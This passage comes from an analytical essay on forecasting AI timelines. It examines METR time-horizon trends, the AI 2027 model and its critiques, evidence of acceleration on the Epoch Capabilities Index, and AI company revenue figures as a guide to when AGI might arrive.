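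A longer horizon also doesn't reduce human work proportionally. According to the same note, an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to fix. Some work isn't worth handing over to an AI with a success rate below 98%. Converting horizons into a research speed-up would require data that METR didn't have on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and fixing code by hand, for tasks of many lengths and models with many different horizons.

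The 80% horizon is also an awkward basis for the most important threshold in a forecast. METR reads it off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. METR's note describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought".

The threshold also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on large, easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at the fast rate. A fairly short horizon on METR's suite might be enough if most of a company's coding is easy to check or can be reorganised to make it so, but even a very long horizon might not be enough if the remaining coding is vague and messy.

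In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. The AI Futures Project gives one reason, that Opus 4.6 impressed him. This is reasonable up to a point, because if a model with an 80% horizon of 70 minutes is already this useful to programmers, replacing them may take a shorter horizon than expected. But one year was still about 1,700 times longer than Opus 4.6's horizon, and no data connected the two. He may also have counted the same model twice, since its measured horizon helped to shorten his estimate of the doubling time and his impression of it lowered the threshold.

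By August the AI Futures Project was saying that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. It added versions of the model based on coding uplift and revenue, and gave uplift the most weight.

### The argument for an infinite horizon

There may be no finite threshold, because of what a horizon is naturally taken to mean. Kokotajlo says in a footnote to the December model that a company should use a model for coding tasks much shorter than its horizon and hire a person for tasks much longer. If an AI beats people at coding tasks of every length, the company should never switch to a person, so the horizon is infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, because doubling a finite number always gives another finite number. So anyone who expects AI to overtake people at every length by some date has to expect the horizon to grow superexponentially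 before then. It could also jump suddenly, but since nobody knows when, Kokotajlo thinks the probability should still rise fairly smoothly over time.

METR, however, measures the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, regardless of how often people succeed. If an AI fails more often at longer tasks, as people do, its horizon on this definition is finite even if it beats people at every length. The *AI 2027* forecasters acknowledged this in their original write-up, saying it wasn't clear that infinite horizons would ever be reached.

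An invented example shows how far apart the two definitions can be. Success rates follow METR's formula, with a slope of 0.5 for people and 0.6 for a model, so the model does relatively worse on long tasks. People have a 50% horizon of 20 hours. If the model's is 12 hours, it beats people on tasks shorter than about one hour. If the model's 50% horizon doubles to 24 hours, that threshold rises to about 60 hours. If the model's slope then falls to 0.5, matching people's, while its 50% horizon stays at 24 hours, it beats people on tasks of every length.

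*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* used METR's data to calculate a time horizon relative to human reliability, and found that it had risen much more steeply than METR's own. This supports the theoretical argument, but METR says the people it timed often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, which would make humans look less reliable than they are and the models look better by comparison.

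The infinity argument seems right to me if the horizon is measured against people. But METR's data measure the horizon at a fixed success rate, so a forecaster who fits a curve to those data and then lets it go to infinity has switched from one definition to the other.

A separate argument, which doesn't depend on infinite time horizons, is that later doublings might be easier, because a person who can handle a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one. The *AI 2027* forecasters guessed that going from one week to one year might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week. titotal doubts this, especially for AI, though neither side has measured the difficulty. titotal's reason is that there are far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones. An amateur with tutorials can complete a week-long job, but a year-long one usually takes someone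 with years of experience.

### The curve in the AI 2027 model

The forecasters behind the original model gave the exponential and superexponential cases about 40% each. In the superexponential case, the first doubling took 4.5 months and every later one took 10% less time than the one before. titotal turned this description into an equation, which can be written as:

*H*(*t*) = *H*0 × 2^*n*, where *n* = ln(1 − *αt* ÷ *T*0) ÷ ln(1 − *α*)

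Here *H*0 is the starting horizon, *T*0 is the first doubling time and *α* is the 10% reduction. The doubling times add up to *T*0 ÷ *α*, or 45 months, at which point the horizon is infinite, whatever it was at the start. Even if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the required horizon a trillion years, the curve would reach the required horizon within 45 months.

titotal concedes that this doesn't make the curve useless, since the forecasters used it only up to their thresholds. But it does mean that *α* largely determines the date, and the original model fixed it at 10% with no uncertainty and little justification. titotal also ran the model backwards and found that its assumptions about AI speeding up research implied that progress in early 2025 was over 60% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3–30%. A widely shared graph of the *AI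 2027* prediction also didn't come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it wasn't representative after checking it against real simulations.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted that the model had important limitations and a few outright errors. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's settings. The response rejected the verdict that the model was bad and argued that modelling combined with intuition beats intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building models, but it isn't evidence that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

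With every setting at its median, the December 2025 model moved the date for a superhuman coder again, from January 2027 in the old superexponential version to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect from AI-assisted research, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns. It also attributes about a year each to slower growth in compute and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised parameters (mostly for the horizon trend). Most of the correction therefore came from parts of the model unrelated to the shape of METR's trend, which remained in dispute.

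### Why the data can't separate the curves

Take the same start of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Here is what happens if the doubling time stays constant, and if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last:

| | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon after 12 months | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| After 24 months | 10 hours | 38 hours |
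| After 36 months | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| Time to reach 1 work-year | 58 months | 34 months |
| Time to reach 3 work-years | 65 months | 35 months |

After a year the curves differ by about a fifth. METR's error bars have historically been a factor of two in each direction, so no measurement could distinguish the curves at that point. Even after two years the gap is under a factor of four. By the time the difference is obvious, the superexponential curve is about to reach the threshold. The table also shows that the choice of threshold matters more if growth is exponential, since tripling it adds seven months on the exponential curve and less than two on the superexponential one.

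In practice the problem is worse, because a forecaster can adjust each curve to fit the past. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The first was the *AI 2027* type, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before. The second had a growth rate that rises steadily but never becomes infinite. They fitted the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the time horizon was infinite on the first curve and a few months on the second.

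METR compared an exponential with a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date, and found that the exponential fit the data on models up to March 2025 much better. This counts against a strong bend in the early data, but it can't rule out a slight bend that becomes important later.

An upward bend wouldn't settle the matter either, because it can have other causes. Kokotajlo noticed that the trend had sped up since 2024 but leaned against calling it superexponential, because progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, which the theory doesn't explain. He thought it more likely that companies had caused the speed-up by rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, and that they couldn't keep scaling it at that pace. Measurement error could also make the trend appear to bend upward, since the human completion times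 for most of METR's longest tasks are estimates.

How much the dispute matters depends on the current doubling time. With Kokotajlo's December settings, replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about 4 months, the exponential trend gave 2030. He wasn't sure that his other settings should stay the same, because someone who believes in an exponential trend must mean something different by a horizon and may need a different threshold. Still, most of the five-year gap disappears if the fast trend since 2024 continues, so whether AI progress has sped up may matter more than whether horizons ever become infinite.

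## The Epoch Capabilities Index: has progress sped up?

If AI progress sped up in 2024, most forecast dates should move years earlier. METR's chart alone isn't enough to establish a speed-up, because it uses only 228 tasks and part of the apparent speed-up came from a change in the set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a second measure with broader coverage. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index.

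A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. Researchers then write a harder test, but nobody can directly compare 30% on the new one with 95% on the old one. The ECI links the two tests by using the scores of models that took both.

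### One scale for models and tests

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, every model has a capability *C*, its ECI score, and every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Educational testers developed this kind of formula to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force estimated capabilities to rise steadily over time.

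Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new model scores 70% on a hard one. They share no test, but a third model took both and scored 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.2, the third model is 11 points above the old one, and the hard test's difficulty is 7 points above the third model. The new model is 4 points above that difficulty, which puts it 22 points above the old model. A comparison that relied on one such link would be unreliable, but Epoch has many. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

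How much one index point raises a score depends on the benchmark. An extra point multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 1.23 on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test with a slope of 0.21, and by 1.08 on WeirdML, a coding test with a slope of 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 13 points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about 11 months for ARC-AGI and two and a half years for WeirdML.

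The Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaningful zero. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. It could have picked 0 and 1 instead, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. The index also has no top score, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, and harder benchmarks can keep extending the scale upwards.

The spacing of ECI scores is also partly a matter of choice. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Equal steps on the ECI represent equal gains only under the formula above. This makes it harder to tell whether progress has sped up, because a different spacing could turn a straight line into a curve, or the reverse.

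Smaller choices also affect the scores. In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The new method can't handle a perfect score, so Epoch counts 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the index's dependence on that cut-off. The cut-off could matter because, on ARC-AGI alone, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 11 points higher than a score of 99%.

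### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracked the best score to date among 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Two straight lines joined at April 2024 fitted these scores better than a single line, with growth rising from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. Epoch's 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Only 17 models set records in those four years, and Epoch didn't compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve. So the data support a speed-up fairly well, but not any particular size or date.

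In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tried more curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola. A flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to some date and checked its predictions for the next six months. Then it moved the date forward and repeated the test.

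Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor across those three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. They started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test doesn't establish whether progress will continue at its new rate or keep speeding up.

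WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fit its data best. Models there get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on that setting. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. If the training focus explains the result, some of the acceleration is specific to what companies train for. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, as one would expect from Ord's argument about easily checked work.

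In its latest update, with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models.

The link to reasoning models is less certain than the speed-up. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that the faster trend in METR's data began in February or March 2024, half a year before o1-preview, and that several non-reasoning models are on it. The early date may be partly due to the fitting method. Epoch's two ECI lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, but the upper line, extended backwards, crosses the lower one in about February. If there was a jump in September, a method that forces the two lines to meet will therefore put the break too early.

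But Epoch's own scores also support the objection. The best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year, up to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, but only a large error would make those two years look alike. Something other than the release of reasoning models was probably already speeding up progress. Epoch says its split isn't clean, because around the same time companies also increased reinforcement learning and the compute that models use to answer.

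The *y-axis* post makes the more basic objection that benchmarks and models aren't independent of each other, so one measurement artefact could have produced the acceleration in both the ECI and METR's data. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of real acceleration than it appears.

### Claude Mythos Preview: eight months of progress in two?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The company's version of the index (AECI) adds internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* read scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos off Anthropic's chart. At Anthropic's earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken six months. On the public index, 8 points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI.

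The eight months in the title come from Anthropic's fitted slopes. With the break at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, which is 4.28 times as fast, so two months at the new rate equal 8.6 months at the old one. With the break one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, growth became only 1.86 times as fast. The estimated speedup therefore depends on where the break is placed, even with the same new model. A slope over two months also depends heavily on when a company announces its models.

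Anthropic may simply have been catching up. On Epoch's public index, Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the trend at release, and Opus 4.6 about 2 points below. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos on the public scale, compared with 159.5 on Epoch's trend line for that date. He adds that 161 is probably slightly too high, because Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A commenter on his post pointed out that the estimate is converted from Anthropic's own numbers, so it isn't an independent measurement. Still, it allows a comparison between Mythos and rival models, and on that comparison the leap looks like ordinary progress for the field.

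Mythos was probably also a much bigger model. Todd infers from its price, about five times higher, that it was about five times larger. A developer can bring later progress forward once by scaling up training an unusual amount, but it can't do that every two months. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation because it came out nine days after Mythos and landed on the old AECI trend. If better research methods had caused the jump, they should have helped Opus 4.7 too, unless they came too late for it.

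The choice of benchmarks also matters. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agentic tasks (in which a model acts on its own over many steps), while scores at the top of Epoch's index depend largely on mathematics. If so, both indexes could be right, and Mythos could be ahead of trend on the tasks most relevant to automating research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises another possibility, that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks.

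The most consequential explanation is that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, which would make the faster pace last. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but wouldn't publish the details. Todd also doubts that earlier models had made researchers productive enough to cause the jump.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump into a 50% time horizon of 87 hours, although it described Mythos as a likely outlier. Todd expected about 40 hours. METR's later interval had an upper bound of 55 hours, which is compatible with Todd's figure but makes 87 hours look too high.

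### Telling a jump from a new trend

After a one-time jump, later models would return to the old trend line or stay a constant distance above it, whereas a lasting increase in the slope would keep widening the gap. The gap didn't keep widening after Mythos. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the public index in June, half a point above the trend. Growth from 161 at even the lower of the two faster AECI rates would have given about 166. By mid-August, no model in Epoch's data had scored higher than Fable 5.

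The question came back in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report. The September trend line gives 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the line and at the very edge of the interval. Bogaart and her colleagues call it just one data point. Here is roughly what the record score would be under three assumptions about what comes next:

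| | January 2027 | May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| New models return to the old trend | 174 | 175 |
| The 6-point lead remains and growth stays at 14 points a year | 176 | 181 |
| Growth doubles to 28 points a year from November | 179 | 188 |

In January the three cases will be too close to separate, since a single model can easily land 4 points from the trend. By May a lasting doubling should be easy to see. The evidence would be more convincing if it came from several companies' models, because then one company catching up or one unusually large training run couldn't explain it. A gradual acceleration would be harder to spot. Epoch AI acknowledges that its original method looks for a single break and that real accelerations might be more continuous.

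### No score for AGI

Forecasters can extend the ECI trend to any date, but there is no agreed score that counts as AGI. The obvious way to find one is to score people on the same scale. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* did this and found that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single difficulty rating is right for both. The post therefore tested a version that gives each test-taker four ability scores, which leaves forecasters without a single number to extrapolate.

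Converting a threshold from METR's time horizon into ECI points doesn't help much. Kokotajlo's one-year horizon for an Automated Coder is 10.7 doublings above Opus 4.6, which has an ECI of 155. If horizons double every 89 to 131 days while the ECI grows by 14 points a year, each doubling is worth 3.4 to 5 points, and the threshold is between 192 and 209. Models would reach that between autumn 2028 and the end of 2029. The time horizon gives the same dates by itself, because the conversion to points and the conversion back to dates both use the rate of 14 points a year. The ECI can show whether progress is speeding up, but a forecaster needs some other quantity, such as time horizon or revenue, to locate the milestone.

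A single score also hides differences between kinds of work. According to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, when GPT-6 Astra first topped the index with 166, it scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. The software score, which reverses the two models' ranking, is more relevant to a forecast of automated coding.

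Like METR's suite, the index leaves out most work that is hard to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's test on its own office work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. Epoch published these results only in October 2026, so nobody knows yet how much an extra ECI point improves performance on such work.

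## AI company revenue as a guide to AGI

No ECI score obviously counts as AGI, but forecasters can compare a company's revenue with the size of the world economy, about $110 trillion a year. In early 2026 Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, used this comparison in a short argument. He assumed that when AGI arrives, the leading AI company will have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion a year at the end of 2025, and it might keep growing at that rate. It would then reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates.

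The upper threshold is almost a tenth of world output. Larsen reasoned that if one company earned that much, the AI industry would probably make up at least half of the economy, which would probably require AGI. He chose the lower threshold only because AGI in 2026 seemed unlikely. His earliest date therefore reflects his existing opinion about timing, and only his latest date is based on revenue.

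He defined AGI as AI whose removal would slow AI research more than removing the humans would, though he thought the argument worked for any reasonable definition. But a few AI companies could reach that milestone long before AI revenue reached a tenth of world output. The milestone is closer to an Automated Coder than to a TED-AI, and $10 trillion is a very cautious upper limit for an Automated Coder.

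Larsen still trusted his revenue range more than other thresholds, because revenue directly reflects what AI does in the world. He was less sure about the growth rate, which he expected to fall at some point.

### What slower growth does to the dates

Here is when Anthropic would reach three levels of revenue, starting from $10 billion at the end of 2025:

| Growth per year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
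|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 7-fold | March 2027 | May 2028 | July 2029 |
| 5-fold | June 2027 | November 2028 | April 2030 |
| 3-fold | February 2028 | March 2030 | April 2032 |

At threefold growth Larsen's latest date moves by more than three years, and his range widens from two years to over four.

Even threefold growth would be extraordinary for a company this big. Epoch AI found seven US companies in the past fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion of annual revenue in under a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each. The group's median growth rate was 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, Anthropic would reach $10 trillion in 2052. Gilead Sciences, helped by a hepatitis drug, and Cheniere Energy, helped by a spike in gas prices, each more than doubled their revenue in a single year from over $10 billion,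 but their revenue then levelled off and shrank.

Lifland made a similar objection in December 2025, after Kokotajlo had extrapolated AI revenue to the point where it made up most of the world economy, which gave a date in the early 2030s. Lifland argued that start-ups' revenue growth normally slows as they get larger and that no company's revenue has ever reached world GDP, so a forecast based only on past companies would be that AGI never arrives. He also pointed out that the date depends on whether one extrapolates OpenAI's revenue or Nvidia's. Kokotajlo largely agreed, but wanted to mix the two methods.

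### Is the argument circular?

Customers probably wouldn't pay one company $10 trillion a year by 2028 for AI much like today's. If revenue can reach that level only after AGI arrives, extending the trend that far assumes AGI, and the chance of $10 trillion by 2028 can't be higher than the chance of AGI by 2028. A sceptic who gives AGI a 5% chance by then will give the revenue at most 5%, and the revenue trend alone won't persuade them otherwise. A ride-hailing company's growth, extended far enough, would also reach an implausible number of drivers.

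The best reply is that past revenue growth is evidence of how fast AI is becoming more useful. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of that year and $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. Someone who expected growth to stall at $1 billion should have become less sceptical when it didn't, and they needn't assume AGI to do so. Other extrapolations also presuppose the capabilities they forecast, since a time horizon can't reach a year without AI that can do year-long tasks. The comparison with ride-hailing also leaves out that AI could in principle do nearly any job, while demand for rides is limited.

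The reply holds for only part of the revenue growth. Epoch AI made a rough estimate of what near-term AI could earn. Work that people can do remotely accounts for perhaps 20% of world output, or $22 trillion. If AI made that work 10% more productive and the AI's seller kept a tenth of the gain, the seller would earn about $220 billion a year. With a 50% productivity gain, it would earn $1.1 trillion, still without AGI. But to earn $10 trillion from the same work, the seller would have to collect 45% of the work's entire value, which is hard to imagine unless AI does most of it. Growth up to about $1 trillion could therefore come from selling more of what customers already buy, but the last tenfold increase probably couldn't, and revenue growth so far is weak evidence about that increase.

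The speed of revenue growth also matters. AI only slightly better than today's might earn $10 trillion after spreading through the economy for a decade. If a company reached that revenue by 2028, businesses would have had no time to reorganise around a limited tool, so the AI would almost have to be able to step into people's jobs as they are. Reaching $10 trillion in 2032 would be weaker evidence of AGI, so slower growth makes revenue a less reliable guide as well as delaying the date.

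### Fitting revenue to capability instead of time

The revenue version of the AI Futures Model relates the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the ECI instead of to the calendar. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(gain in ECI ÷ 15)

The modellers guess what the leading company's revenue will be when an Automated Coder arrives. The fitted curve then converts that guess into a required level of capability, as METR's trend does in the original version.

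At Epoch's latest rate of 14 ECI points a year, the formula gives 8.6-fold annual revenue growth. If a chip shortage halved the rate to 7 points, revenue would grow only 2.9-fold a year. A trend line fitted to revenue by date would miss that slowdown. If AI research doubled the rate to 28 points, revenue would grow 74-fold a year, but no company could sign contracts and find data centres that quickly. The formula also assumes that customers respond to better models immediately. Taken literally, it implies that the 8-point ECI gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 should multiply revenue by 3.4.

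The fit also leaves out several factors that change revenue without changing capability. A company that raises the share of its computing power serving customers from 30% to 60% can double its sales with the same models, but it can't double that share again. It can raise its margins and so earn more from each hour of computing. Prices can also fall. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Adding that back would raise third-quarter growth from 47% to 52%, if customers had used just as much at the old prices.

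The AI Futures Project acknowledges these gaps and uses judgment to deal with them. Its forecasters expected Anthropic's tenfold annual growth to slow soon, so their median estimates of the current growth rate were between fivefold and sevenfold a year. The model assumes the ECI grows 15 points a year, so these estimates imply that each tenfold rise in revenue corresponds to 18 to 21 ECI points, instead of the 15 implied by tenfold annual growth.

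### Why revenue is hard to fake

Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model on problems that resemble a test, but it is much harder to get thousands of companies to keep paying for something useless. Todd also thinks prices are more likely to understate AI's value than overstate it, because developers must compete with free open models.

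Anthropic's figures fit this view. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that customers who were already buying from the company a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. They would be unlikely to do that if the product disappointed them. Azhar (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of revenue comes from models no more than six months old. That suggests customers pay for improvements, although many presumably just switch to the newest model whenever it comes out.

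Still, a company can increase revenue by selling below cost or through business that has little to do with capability. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that OpenAI's advertising business grew from $2 billion to $3 billion a year, about 6% of the company's total revenue. That growth is evidence about ChatGPT's audience, not about how close AI is to automating research. Revenue could also lag well behind capability just when the lag matters most, because a company that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers earns nothing from it directly.

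### What counts as revenue

Anthropic's latest figure, about $81 billion a year on 31 October 2026, comes from the registration documents for its November share sale. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, explains the calculation:

run-rate revenue = 13 × usage fees over the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

Suppose a company collects $5 billion in usage fees over 28 days and $1 billion a month in subscriptions. Its run-rate revenue is 13 times the usage fees plus 12 times the subscriptions, or $77 billion. If customers use 10% more in the next 28 days, the figure rises by $6.5 billion, whether or not they keep using that much. Anthropic warns in its documents that holidays can swing the number and that nobody outside the company has verified it.

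Booked revenue is what a company earned over a past period under standard accounting rules. Anthropic booked $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is $67.8 billion at a yearly rate. That figure is an average for July to September, so if the company was growing, its run rate at the end of the quarter should have been higher. At the pace of growth between the second and third quarters, it should have been about 21% higher. But Ehsan calculates a run rate of about $71 billion on 30 September, which is only 5% higher. Unless the two measures include different things, Anthropic's growth had almost stalled by September and then picked up again, with a 14% rise in October.

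Companies also account for sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross accounting. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain partner sales and records only its own share. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the report. OpenAI's own figure was $50 billion, and the $70 billion was an attempt to restate its revenue by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

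Anthropic's published revenue was over 40% higher than OpenAI's at the end of September, but with gross accounting for both companies, their revenues were nearly equal.

For a forecast date, choosing between gross and net revenue matters less than using the same measure throughout. If revenue triples each year, a 40% difference in the figure equals less than four months of growth. But a forecaster who compares a net figure from March with a gross one from September will measure almost sixfold yearly growth instead of threefold, and an error like that in the growth rate can move the date by years.

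### The record so far

OpenAI's revenue has followed a steady trend for longer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that revenue growth had slowed from 13.8-fold a year during 2023 to 3.2-fold a year from then until August 2025, when annualized revenue was $13 billion. Extending the 3.2-fold trend to the end of September 2026 gives $50 billion. According to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, OpenAI told investors that the September figure was almost exactly that, so a trend published a year earlier had predicted it very well.

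Two months later the same line gives $61 billion, but OpenAI was still at about $50 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) adds that this was 20% below the company's hopes. Even growth at the bottom of Epoch's 90% interval would have given $56 billion. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the stall to OpenAI's newest model, as Landymore's sources do. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so the model can't explain why revenue was flat in October. Two flat months don't end a trend, especially after a quarter in which revenue grew by almost 50%, but they do show that a company can release a model with one of the highest ECI scores without its sales rising straight away.

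Anthropic's growth has been faster and much less even. The revenue below comes from the figures Rijo reports, and the computing costs from Sacra, a research firm, or from its ratios:

| 2026 | Booked revenue | Computing and infrastructure costs | Revenue per dollar of those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
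| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Revenue in the third quarter was more than twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Annualized, those rates are 36-fold and 4.6-fold, so a single quarter is a poor guide to annual growth. Annualized rates also confuse people. InterCapital quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter alone, whereas Todd gives 81-fold as the annualized rate, which means revenue tripled over the three months.

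The most recent growth is slower. Annualized revenue was $47 billion in late May, by InterCapital's figures, and reached $81 billion five months later, a growth rate of a little under fourfold a year. October's growth alone was close to fivefold at an annual rate. Both rates are below the AI Futures Project's range of fivefold to sevenfold, and far below tenfold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, guessed in late October that growth was picking up again, which the October figure supports. Anthropic warns in its own documents that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

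Anthropic's revenue history supports widely different forecasts. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026), the investment adviser Cape Fear Advisors measured eight growth rates from the documents, and even the slowest put the next year's revenue at about $193 billion. Assuming the third quarter's slowdown would continue gave $82 billion.

Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in early 2026 that the slowdown has barely delayed Larsen's timetable so far. From $81 billion at the end of October, revenue would reach $10 trillion in December 2028 if it grew tenfold a year, in October 2029 if fivefold, and in March 2031 if threefold. At any of these rates, it would pass his lower threshold of $100 billion by mid-January 2027. If that happens without AGI, the low end of his range will be ruled out, leaving a very high upper limit and mostly guesswork below it.

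An older projection also casts doubt on the thresholds. In early 2025, FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* described how OpenAI could reach $100 billion a year by mid-2027, as the *AI 2027* scenario required. About two-thirds of the revenue had to come from agents that could do whole jobs, or large parts of them, with little oversight. To get there, OpenAI now has to double its revenue in seven months, which is roughly its previous growth rate. Anthropic is closer to $100 billion, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says its biggest driver of growth has been Claude Code, a coding tool. A market for agents has appeared, but so far a large part of it is programmers paying for help, which suggests that reaching $100 billion requires less capable AI than FutureSearch expected.

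### Market share and chips

One company's revenue can grow because customers switch from another, so Todd looks at the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its revenue. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

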